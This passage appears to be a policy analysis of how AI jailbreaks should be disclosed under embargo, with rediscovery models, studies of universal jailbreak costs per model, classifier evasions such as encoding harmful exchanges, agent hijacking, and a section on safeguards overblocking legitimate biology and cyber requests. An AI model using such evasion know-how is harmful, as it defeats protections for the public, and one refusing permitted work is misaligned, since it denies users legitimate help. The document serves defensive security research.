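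### A simple model of how long a secret lasts

Suppose that someone else finds a flaw at a constant rate r per day. Then the chance that it is still secret after T days is

e^(−rT)

and the chance that somebody has overtaken the embargo is 1 − e^(−rT). A constant rate means that every day carries the same risk, however long the secret has already lasted. The average wait until rediscovery is 1/r days.

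At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, r is about 0.00016 per day, and someone else finds the same weakness during a 90-day embargo about 1.4% of the time. If rediscovery takes 30 days on average, this happens about 95% of the time. The 30-day average is an illustration, not a measurement of AI-found flaws or jailbreaks.

| Assumed rate of rediscovery | Overtaken in 7 days | In 30 days | In 90 days |
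|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND, yearly clear-out) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 12.7% a year (Herr and colleagues) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Average wait of one year (Brown) | 1.9% | 7.9% | 22% |
| Average wait of 30 days (illustration) | 21% | 63% | 95% |

A constant rate fits some of the software data badly. At a constant rate, Android's yearly figure of 21.9% would mean that others find about 6% of flaws within three months, but Herr and colleagues observed 20.2%. For Chrome, the same calculation gives less than 3%, and they observed 9.5%. Part of the gap may arise because duplicate reports stop once a patch is out, which would make the yearly figure too low. In either case, scaling down a yearly rate understates the risk during the first weeks, when most embargoes run.

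The model also assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find. Suppose half of them take others 10 days to find on average and the other half take 1,000 days. The overall average is 505 days, and at a constant rate based on that average, others would find 16% of flaws during a 90-day embargo. The true share would be about 54%, because others would find almost all of the easy flaws. The flaws still secret after 90 days would nearly all be hard ones, and most would stay secret for a long time.

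Discoveries can also cluster. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for about two years before two teams found it independently within days of each other in 2014. A new tool, or a rumour about where to look, can raise the rate of discovery for everyone at once. The release of a more capable AI model probably raises it for many flaws together, in which case last year's rate is a poor basis for predicting next month's.

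### How hard it is to find a universal jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an attacker could find universal jailbreaks in four leading models. The work comes from FAR.AI, the non-profit Gleave runs, and Gleave took part in it. The researchers took 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, and another 500 that an experienced tester put together. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

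| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

A random search would need about 16 combinations on average to find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, and more than three quarters of the expert's choices worked. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine.

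The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are weaker evidence than they might seem, because Timm and colleagues used only fixed prompts. They left out methods that adjust an attack to the model's answers, which can work better on well-defended models but cost much more to run. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The dollar figures also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

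The UK AI Security Institute has measured how long its own experts take to jailbreak AI models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared two models released six months apart and found that the second took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of harmful request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies gave times of about 30 minutes for some companies' models, five hours for others, and about ten minutes for requests that developers guard less closely.

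These times give a rough rate. If a jailbreak takes H hours of expert work to find, and people around the world put in h hours of comparable work each day, then r = h/H. With H at five hours, an average wait of 30 days would imply a worldwide total of only ten minutes of work a day. The real effort is surely greater for a popular model, so 30 days may be too long an estimate for models like those the institute tested in 2025. It could easily be too short for the best-defended models of 2026, for which H might be hundreds of hours or more.

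According to the summary of Davies's talk, how well a model resists jailbreaks depends more on the developer's investment in safeguards than on the model's capability, which explains less than 10% of the variation between models. Developers can therefore lower the rate of rediscovery, which software vendors can't easily do for a flaw already in their code.

Defenders also have some time after an attacker rediscovers a software flaw, because the attacker still has to build a working exploit. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to do this. Someone who finds a jailbreak can usually use it right away.

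### The same jailbreak or a different one

Two people may jailbreak the same model with prompts that have hardly a word in common, whereas people who find a memory flaw in a browser have usually found the same lines of code.

FAR.AI's techniques combine into more than 100 million distinct prompts. If the random sample was representative, about six million of them would be universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5. A second person searching at random would almost certainly never find the first person's exact prompt, but would soon find another that was also a universal jailbreak. Counting only identical prompts would therefore give a rediscovery rate near zero, even though keeping the first prompt secret would protect almost nobody.

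Many of these six million prompts share a technique and differ only in details. Timm and colleagues expected prompts copied word for word from the internet to work poorly, because developers block the ones that circulate widely, so they built new prompts around the same ideas. Random search and the expert also did best in the same places, with a correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations of area and vulnerable model. Some agreement was to be expected because both drew on the same set of techniques, but the correlation still suggests that independent searchers will tend to find the same weak points.

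It therefore seems best to treat two jailbreaks as the same if one repair would stop both. Herr and colleagues did something similar for software, counting a closely related flaw as a rediscovery if it was functionally identical. A jailbreak that survives the repair counts as different, but an attacker who finds it is just as dangerous to the people the safeguard should protect.

Bounties could provide much better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic can see when two participants report the same weakness, and how many days apart. Participants can't easily share findings with each other, because their agreements require secrecy. The companies could publish the share of duplicates and the typical delay without describing any method, as Bugcrowd did for software. These figures would still leave out attackers who use jailbreaks instead of reporting them, and small private programmes would see fewer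 duplicates than a public one.

### What easy rediscovery means for an embargo

When others can easily find a jailbreak, a long embargo adds little protection. In the simple model, an embargo of T days gives an average of (1 − e^(−rT))/r days during which nobody else has the method. If others take 30 days on average to find it (r = 1/30), a 7-day embargo gives about 6 days of secrecy, a 30-day embargo gives 19, and a 90-day embargo gives 28 or 29. Extending the embargo from 30 days to 90 gains less than 10 days of secrecy. For most of the 60 extra days, on average, somebody else knows the method, while the public and other developers may not.

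Publishing a weakness also does less harm when others can easily find it themselves. The details of a jailbreak save a skilled attacker roughly the cost of finding one. For Grok 4.5, that was about $58 with FAR.AI's software, which is unlikely to deter someone planning to build a chemical weapon.

But even if another person may soon find the same jailbreak, posting it online gives it to people who would never have searched for it or who lack the skill to adapt an old technique. Some attackers will make the effort. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Others are impulsive or lazy, and a few hours of work may stop them. Publishing an easily found jailbreak before the developer has blocked it could therefore still do harm, though less than publishing one that is hard to find. Early publication also has fewer benefits than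 it does in software, because users have no patch to install. So a short embargo makes more sense than none, especially if the developer can respond within days.

Rare and expensive jailbreaks are harder to judge. If the average wait were five years, someone else would find the jailbreak during a 90-day embargo only about 5% of the time. Secrecy would work, and publication would give attackers something that few could find alone, which favours a long embargo. But the people most likely to find such a jailbreak are well-funded and patient, and they won't report it. A government or a large criminal group can easily afford $14,000, and RAND's data show that a private group can keep an exploit for years without the public noticing.

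The effort needed to find a jailbreak can also fall quickly. A jailbreak that takes a specialist months to find today might take next year's AI model an afternoon, much as Bachmeyer feared for software flaws. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak is therefore a reason to keep it secret for now, but doesn't guarantee that it will stay secret.

Graders using the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale estimate how easily an attacker could obtain a method, which the scale calls discoverability. A developer could test this directly by giving a second team the same access as the finder, a fixed budget and no hints. If the team found the same weakness or an equivalent one within a few days, a long embargo would be hard to justify. If it found nothing, the developer would have some evidence for a longer embargo. The developer could repeat the test whenever a new model or search tool came out.

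## What counts as a fix for a safeguard

Even a short embargo is worthwhile only if the developer can make the jailbreak harder to use in that time. Fixes can fail even in ordinary software. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents vulnerable programs to attack and repair, and examined 524 cases in which the original exploit no longer worked. A different exploit worked in 92 of them, or about 18%. Some of these repairs were unfinished, so the patches that vendors ship probably do better.

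A good software patch removes the flaw, while a change to a safeguard usually only makes a jailbreak less likely to work. The model can still give the dangerous answer, and the safeguard has to recognise every way of asking for it. Anthropic thinks that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that software flaws are generally easier to patch. So a developer's announcement that it has fixed a jailbreak isn't very informative. Outsiders need to know how often the method still works, whether altered versions work, and how many legitimate requests the change blocks.

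### What a developer can change

Some times in this table come from published cases, but the times for blocking a prompt, redesigning classifiers and retraining a model are estimates.

| Change | Time | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reported prompt | Minutes or hours | Reworded prompts |
| Retrain a classifier on variants | About a day to a few weeks | Methods unlike the training examples |
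| Redesign the classifiers | Probably months | Methods nobody has thought of yet |
| Retrain the model to refuse | Probably weeks or more | Persistent or unusual prompting |
| Ban the account | Immediate, once detected | New accounts, and attackers who succeed early |
| Restrict access | Hours to switch a model off, longer to verify users | Misuse by approved users |

A developer can block a reported prompt by filtering out any text that matches a certain pattern. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write such patterns from a single example of each jailbreak. The patterns cut the success rate of similar prompts more than 15-fold but worked noticeably less well on altered versions.

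Retraining a classifier takes longer and covers more. The developer generates many variants of the jailbreak, adds harmless requests that resemble them, and trains the classifier to tell the two apart. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, give a detailed timetable from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that has largely automated this work:

- Staff spend about two hours confirming the new threat and collecting at least 30 examples.
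- Language models take about five hours to write some 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless.
- Checking these takes about three hours. The system keeps every example that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easier ones.
- Training takes about six hours, plus another eight if the result isn't good enough.

The process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did it by hand. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training text, and staff took over. Sangfor's classifier is small and handles only single exchanges, and the 16 to 24 hours do not include the review before release. Anthropic needed up to two and a half weeks for the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique on Fable 5, although it was also negotiating with the government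 at the time.

Ming and colleagues point out that retraining the model itself is expensive because its refusals are part of the same weights as everything else it has learned. Retraining is also a less dependable fix. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that users can coax nearly all large language models past their conversational refusals, which it called a longstanding limitation. A developer is therefore unlikely to retrain a model in response to a single report.

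Account bans work best against someone still looking for a jailbreak, because failed attempts attract attention. Bans are much less useful once a working method is circulating, since a new user may succeed on the first try.

A developer can also limit who gets the riskiest capabilities. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and is now developing ways to give verified researchers fuller access, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Verification means fewer people could misuse those capabilities, but a dishonest researcher or someone using a stolen account still could.

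### Hosted and open-weight models

Silvanovich defines the patch gap as the time between when a fix is released and when the user installs it. A hosted model has almost no patch gap because its developer updates it centrally, though there may be a short one if other companies also run the model. When Fable 5 came back in July, Anthropic restored it on its own services first and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible.

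The developer of an open-weight model can publish a version that refuses more, or a separate classifier to run alongside it. A company that uses the model for a public chatbot may well install either. But an attacker with their own copy would have to install the fix themselves, and can keep using the old version instead. The patch gap therefore never closes for attackers, so a finder who waits for a complete fix before publishing will never publish.

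### How quickly developers have responded

The fastest published fix was for a different kind of problem. In July 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws could have let an attacker control the systems the agent had access to during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

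Both flaws were ordinary software vulnerabilities. CAISI first thought nobody could exploit them, but then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which planted text takes over the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Repairing the software would have stopped it even if the agent remained just as easy to hijack. The one-day fix is therefore good evidence that a company can patch its own servers quickly, but weak evidence of how quickly it could fix a jailbreak.

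The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025, a case closer to a jailbreak report. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI made engineering changes to its products, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further. Some of the weaknesses were configuration errors that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, and these were presumably among the easiest to repair.

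The two teams met about once a week, and AISI tested again after each round of changes. OpenAI doesn't say how long any single fix took, but this schedule suggests days or weeks. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off bans for AISI, but an ordinary user who triggered that many flags would probably have been banned before finishing.

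AISI and CAISI also tested Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic's responses varied with the weakness. It patched one that let hidden instructions fool the classifiers. When the testers built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a form the classifiers missed, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports the restructuring but not how long it took.

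In a more recent case, outside testers at AISI could not confirm that OpenAI's fix worked. AISI had developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, The Decoder reports. But a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

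OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, mitigates them and tests again. It also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks of this model as well, according to the security company Penligent.

### How well the changes hold up

Anthropic has published more test results for its Constitutional Classifiers than most developers have for any safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest published version, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A check that takes very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, which assesses the question and answer together.

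Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. A method that worked on more than five counted as a high-risk weakness, and one that worked on all eight as a universal jailbreak.

| Version, newest first | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check plus larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |
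| Small classifier plus larger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |

The newest version survived about 1,700 hours of testing, but it is uncertain whether it is stronger than the previous one. If the two were equally strong, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 high-risk weaknesses on average, and testers would find one or none nearly half the time. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks of the previous version, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

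Results from the oldest design are also a reason for caution. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak. When Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack a later implementation, the testers found four, after an average of 27 hours' work each.

In 2024, Peng and colleagues studied what happens after a developer learns of a particular jailbreak. They took six known methods and gave the defender one successful example of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each method, and the researchers trained a classifier on them. The classifier cut the success rate of the same methods more than 240-fold. It cut the success rate of altered versions it had not seen more than 15-fold, so roughly one in sixteen of the altered prompts that used to work still did.

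Attacks using the original and altered methods succeeded about 12% of the time overall when the classifier had trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it had also trained on all the imitations.

A success rate of 1.3% may still be enough for an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance, the attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 53 attempts, which software can make quickly. But if monitoring flags most of the failures, the developer may ban the account before then. Retraining a classifier and banning accounts therefore work better together.

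Peng and colleagues also chose their altered versions in advance and did not adapt them to the new classifier. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested several defences with attacks adapted to them, got past them, and concluded that defences tested only on fixed sets of attacks should not count as robust. The 15-fold figure therefore probably overstates the protection against a determined attacker.

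Later work has made this kind of response faster and more automatic. The system in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) detects unusual prompts and learns from them. It reached its best performance after a median of two update steps, although some jailbreaks took up to 38. When Ming and colleagues tested it on six new threats, it never reacted to two of them because the harmful requests looked like ordinary text.

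Sangfor's system, which relies on staff to confirm each threat, did better. Ming and colleagues tested it on attacks that other researchers had built with three of the techniques it had learned to block. After retraining, the classifier's score rose from 71–82 to 92–97. A score of 100 would mean that it missed no attacks and blocked nothing harmless. These results suggest that retraining can help block a technique and not just the reported prompts, but they don't show what would happen if attackers studied the new classifier.

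Even an incomplete fix can help if it forces attackers to use more awkward prompts. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions, disguised in the ways that two jailbreaks required. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and to 49% with the other, so an attacker who gets past the classifier this way gets worse help. The researchers point out that the gap between the two results suggests a cleverer disguise might reduce accuracy less.

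A fix can also stop working when the developer next changes the classifier. To guard against this, Sangfor tests each new version on the older threats and deploys it only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. Other developers could do the same by keeping every reported jailbreak as a permanent test.

### The cost in refused requests

A developer could stop nearly every jailbreak for biological weapons by refusing to discuss biology. Anthropic came close to doing so with Fable 5.

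A "safety margin" is deliberate overblocking, in which a classifier blocks harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak may then unlock only answers within the margin, which would do little harm. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. A developer can therefore respond to a jailbreak report by widening the margin, but the classifier will then block more legitimate requests.

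Overblocking is easy to see in cybersecurity, where Anthropic admits to blocking a large fraction of low-risk requests that it would mostly expect to allow. In June, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company adjusted its classifiers to new threats.

Making a safeguard precise seems to take longer than blocking broadly. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for its biology classifier, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. As a result, Fable 5 began handing about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in August. Questions about lab results or schoolwork now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't.

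A safeguard can have a low average refusal rate and still often refuse a small group of users. The average was 0.05% in Cunningham and colleagues' test and 0.38% for Anthropic's first published classifiers, or 5,000 and 38,000 refusals in ten million exchanges. Most people never ask about pathogens, so a virologist may face refusals all day while the average hardly changes. Developers should also report the rate for people working in the affected field.

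A safeguard can block more jailbreaks without refusing more legitimate requests. Before retraining, Sangfor's classifier caught 97% of harmful requests framed as role-play, but it also blocked 67% of harmless ones. Afterwards it caught 98% and blocked fewer than 2% of the harmless ones. It had been blocking requests because of their role-play style, and retraining it on harmless examples in the same style corrected this. Such gains are less likely where harmful and legitimate requests are for the same thing.

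### Can developers fix jailbreaks?

Google holds that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They point to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Each view is correct for some weaknesses.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right about configuration errors, which a developer can correct directly, and about techniques that leave recognisable traces in the text. Sangfor's results suggest that a company can often block such techniques within a day or so if it already has a separate classifier and a way to retrain it. This is harder for a company that relies mainly on trained refusals.

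Google's view fits weaknesses in the design of the safeguards. For example, a classifier given only the answer can't reliably recognise harm that depends on the question, so Cunningham and colleagues built one that uses both. Google's view also fits cases where attackers and defenders need the same help. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on that model's safety report, thezvi argues that defensive cyber work involves much of the same work as an attack. Retraining can't remove this overlap, though a developer can decide which users get the help.

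Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a fix. A developer can often stop a reported jailbreak and its close variants in days, but preventing new jailbreaks may take years, if it is possible at all. Google's argument is therefore a poor reason not to act on individual reports, because a developer can stop the reported jailbreaks while it works on preventing new ones.

A fast response may still come too late. Peng and colleagues note that a fast response works best when each harmful answer does little damage on its own and an attacker needs many of them. If a single answer could cause a disaster, a developer can't rely on repairing the safeguard afterwards, and restricting access in advance makes more sense.

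### What should end the embargo

If the embargo ended as soon as the developer shipped a change, the developer could block only the reported prompt and declare the weakness fixed. The finder could then publish a method that still worked with a few words changed. The developer also has the most to gain from calling the change a fix.

A retest by the finder is better evidence, but it shouldn't decide the publication date either. AISI had a close working relationship with OpenAI and still couldn't check the final safeguards for GPT-5.5. If publication depended on a successful retest, a developer could delay it by withholding what the finder needs for the test. A finder could also keep discovering variants and never agree that the jailbreak was fixed.

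Software has a similar problem. In *P2Patch* (2026), an AI system repairs a program and then attacks its own patch for a limited number of rounds. If it finds no further exploit, this shows only that it ran out of rounds before finding one.

Project Zero publishes flaws whether or not they are fixed, which supports using a date alone to decide when to publish. Silvanovich expects disputes over what counts as fixed to get harder as vendors try remedies other than patches, such as temporarily switching off part of a program. With a fixed date, Project Zero can describe how users are protected without making "a binary judgement with consequences for the vendor". A classifier update is also a remedy other than a patch, and outsiders can't see the code it changes.

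The best rule for jailbreaks is probably to set a publication date when the finder reports the weakness, and to retest the safeguard before that date. The result informs what the finder publishes but doesn't by itself change the date. If an early retest shows that the fix works, both sides can agree to publish sooner. The public should still learn on the set date if the weakness remains, though the finder need not release a working prompt.

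The retest should produce numbers instead of a pass or fail. The finder could run her original method many times, try a set of generated variants, and then spend a fixed number of hours looking for a new way through. The developer should also measure how many harmless requests the change blocks. A few failed attempts prove little, because if a jailbreak still worked 1% of the time, 20 independent attempts would all fail about 82% of the time. The finder would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate was below 1%, and that result would apply only to the prompts she tried.

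For an open-weight model, which can never be fully fixed, only a date can end the embargo.

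## Telling other developers and governments under embargo

When a jailbreak works on several developers' models, a finder who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed, but each additional company that learns of it might leak it. Software security has the same problem because many products contain the same code.

### How software handles shared flaws

A finder who can't reach a vendor, or doesn't know which products a flaw affects, can ask a coordinator for help. CERT/CC describes its own process roughly as follows:

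1. The finder reports the flaw and asks for assistance.
2. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It declines some valid reports, for instance because the flaw isn't severe or it lacks the staff.
3. It contacts the vendor and plans to publish an advisory, typically 45 days after its first attempt at contact.
4. It helps the vendor develop and test a patch and warn "downstream" vendors, whose products contain the first vendor's code. If the vendor doesn't answer, CERT/CC tries to warn the downstream vendors itself.
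5. Where possible, CERT/CC and the vendor give downstream vendors the patch privately before publication.
6. A week or two before the date, CERT/CC sends a draft of the advisory to the vendors and the finder for comment.
7. On the agreed day, CERT/CC usually publishes its advisory, and the vendor and finder typically publish their own.

The finder accepts CERT/CC's decisions about the process but still owns the information and may publish it at any time. The embargo therefore depends on both the finder and the vendors keeping the information confidential.

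FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has guidelines for cases that involve several vendors. It advises companies to build contacts before they need them, use a coordinator where appropriate, and prepare to respond quickly if the flaw becomes public early.

Linux distributions, which package much of the same open-source software, warn each other about vulnerabilities through private mailing lists. These lists allow a vulnerability to be kept secret for at most 14 days, which encourages finders to work with the program's own developers first and tell the distributions only when a patch is nearly ready. Most of the people told in advance then have to keep the secret only for a short time.

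### Why Project Zero tells only the vendor

Organisations affected by a flaw sometimes ask Google's Project Zero for its report before publication. The team normally refuses, and it asks vendors not to pass its reports on unnecessarily. It has seen sharing under embargo lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. It doesn't normally give other Google teams early access to reports on other companies' software either, even though Google relies on some of it.

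Sharing under embargo can delay patches because a vendor that is ready may have to wait for others that aren't. Inconsistent choices about whom to include are also unfair, since a large company may get a warning while its smaller competitor's users stay exposed. As an alternative, Project Zero announces publicly and early that it has reported a flaw, so that companies that depend on the product know to expect a patch.

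### The PHP leak of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose language is known. In October 2026, its security team was preparing patches for two critical flaws that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

One of the flaws dated back to a 2024 security audit. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, partly because the options might have broken existing software. Work stopped and restarted over months. A review by AI companies in August 2026 finally drew serious attention to both flaws.

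The team planned to release the patches and publish the flaws at 2 p.m. GMT on 21 October. The day before, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' identifiers and the affected versions, and revealed that attackers could take over servers. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the post got the date wrong and overstated the severity, but that a security company soon confirmed the identifiers. The user later said they hadn't known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The EU's and Britain's cybersecurity authorities told organisations to prepare to patch immediately, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

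The PHP Foundation also accused Chainguard, a software supplier, of breaking the embargo before the patches came out (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks justified shipping the fixes early. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up and that Chainguard made the wrong decision.

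Several security companies did see attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026). Amazon recorded one four days before the patches (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). The forum post came later, so it can't have caused that attempt. If the attempt was real, either somebody inside the embargo had leaked the flaw or an attacker had found it independently. People inside an embargo usually can't tell which has happened, and the more people they have told, the harder it is to rule out a leak.

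Releasing a fix early should be less risky for hosted AI models than for software such as PHP. Anyone who gets an early PHP fix can compare it with the old code to look for the flaw. An AI developer that retrains a classifier publishes no code, so attackers learn only that certain requests have stopped working. Developers whose models share a jailbreak can therefore each fix it as soon as they are ready, and need to agree only on when to publish the details.

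But hints about jailbreaks are probably more dangerous than hints about software flaws. The forum post contained no exploit, and an attacker who read it still had to locate two flaws in a large body of code. A skilled person might be able to rebuild a jailbreak from one sentence describing the general idea.

### How much risk each extra recipient adds

The simple model of rediscovery can also include leaks. If others find a jailbreak at a rate of r per day, and each of n recipients leaks it at a rate of l per day, the chance that it is still secret after T days is

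e^(−(r + n·l)T)

Suppose the finder tells ten companies, and each would leak the jailbreak once every 1,000 days on average. This rate is invented, since nobody seems to have measured the real one.

| Average wait until someone else finds it | Chance it is out within 30 days, nobody told | Chance it is out within 30 days, ten companies told |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63% | 73% |
| 5 years | 1.6% | 27% |

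A finder should warn many developers quickly about an easily found jailbreak, but be much more selective about one that almost nobody else could find. Telling ten companies about an easily found jailbreak adds little risk, and they need the warning because attackers may soon have the method. When a jailbreak is very hard to find, the main risk comes from the recipients, and other developers need the warning less urgently because few attackers know the method.

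### CERT/CC's experience with jailbreaks

David Kuszmar discovered a jailbreak of ChatGPT-4o in November 2024. SC Media, citing BleepingComputer, reports that he tried to contact OpenAI directly, without success, and then reported the jailbreak through CERT/CC's online case system. CERT/CC published a note about it on 30 January 2025.

Kuszmar also reported one of the two jailbreaks in the note that CERT/CC published that April. Kuszmar's jailbreak worked on services from eight companies, and the other, reported by a different finder, worked on services from seven of those companies. Each jailbreak used almost the same wording on every service it affected.

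CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days' notice, Meta 38 and X 17. CERT/CC names Microsoft's Copilot as affected but does not list Microsoft among the companies it notified.

The published record contains a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in the model's architecture. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, but elsewhere in the same note it names DeepSeek's service as affected. CERT/CC said it had received no statement from the other six companies on its list, yet it also wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. Some companies may have replied privately, but a reader can't tell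 which models were safer by the time of publication.

So a coordinator can reach competing AI companies in several countries, but it can't make them answer. CERT/CC considered these jailbreaks low severity on their own, so the case is weak evidence about how it would handle a jailbreak that helped with a biological weapon.

CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* adds that it isn't always clear what people in AI expect from a disclosure policy, or what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean. It also finds that vendors new to disclosure are often surprised by it and reopen arguments that the software industry had decades ago. It lists the usual stages of their reaction, from denial and anger to acceptance.

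### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers can also warn each other without a coordinator. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement routinely, much as companies share crash data from autonomous vehicles. Members would exchange data for training classifiers as well as warnings about particular jailbreaks. This could save a lot of work, because a company that has already generated thousands of variants of a jailbreak could pass them on.

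Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the others in hours, in months or not at all. The agreement gives little help to people who find jailbreaks. An outsider who reports one to a member can't check whether the other members have heard about it, and may have signed a non-disclosure agreement that makes it risky to tell them directly.

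### Coordinated flaw disclosure and its appeal panel

Cattell and colleagues' framework, coordinated flaw disclosure, mainly concerns what happens when a developer rejects a report. Each developer would first publish a detailed model card, which states what its system is for (its intent) and which problems it excludes (its scope). A finder would then submit examples of outputs that the system should not produce and argue that they violate the card.

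The developer would check whether the examples support the report and decide whether they violate the card. The finder could appeal any rejection to an independent panel. The panel could examine confidential data from the developer, so the two sides could settle the dispute without arguing in public. Once a report was accepted, the system would keep the report's examples and test later versions of the model against them.

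In ordinary CVD, if a vendor rejects a report, the finder can only publish the flaw and argue for recognition. Publishing a dangerous jailbreak would be reckless, so an appeal panel is more useful for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an event at the DEF CON 32 security conference tested the approach, with detailed model cards and a panel to settle disputes. But disputes are much easier to settle in a conference exercise than with a company that has a product to protect.

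The framework fits shared jailbreaks less well, because it measures each report against one model's card. The same jailbreak might violate OpenAI's card but not the card of a company that releases an unguarded model for others to build on. Cattell and colleagues also let a developer exclude known problems that it can't or doesn't intend to fix within a year. A developer could use this to exclude jailbreaks, and the panel would then have nothing to enforce.

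### FLARE-AI

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, participants in a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI systems called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI, and better infrastructure for sharing reported flaws. Longpre and others developed these ideas in a 2025 paper. FLARE-AI is their attempt to build the reporting form and some of the infrastructure.

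To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems from AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
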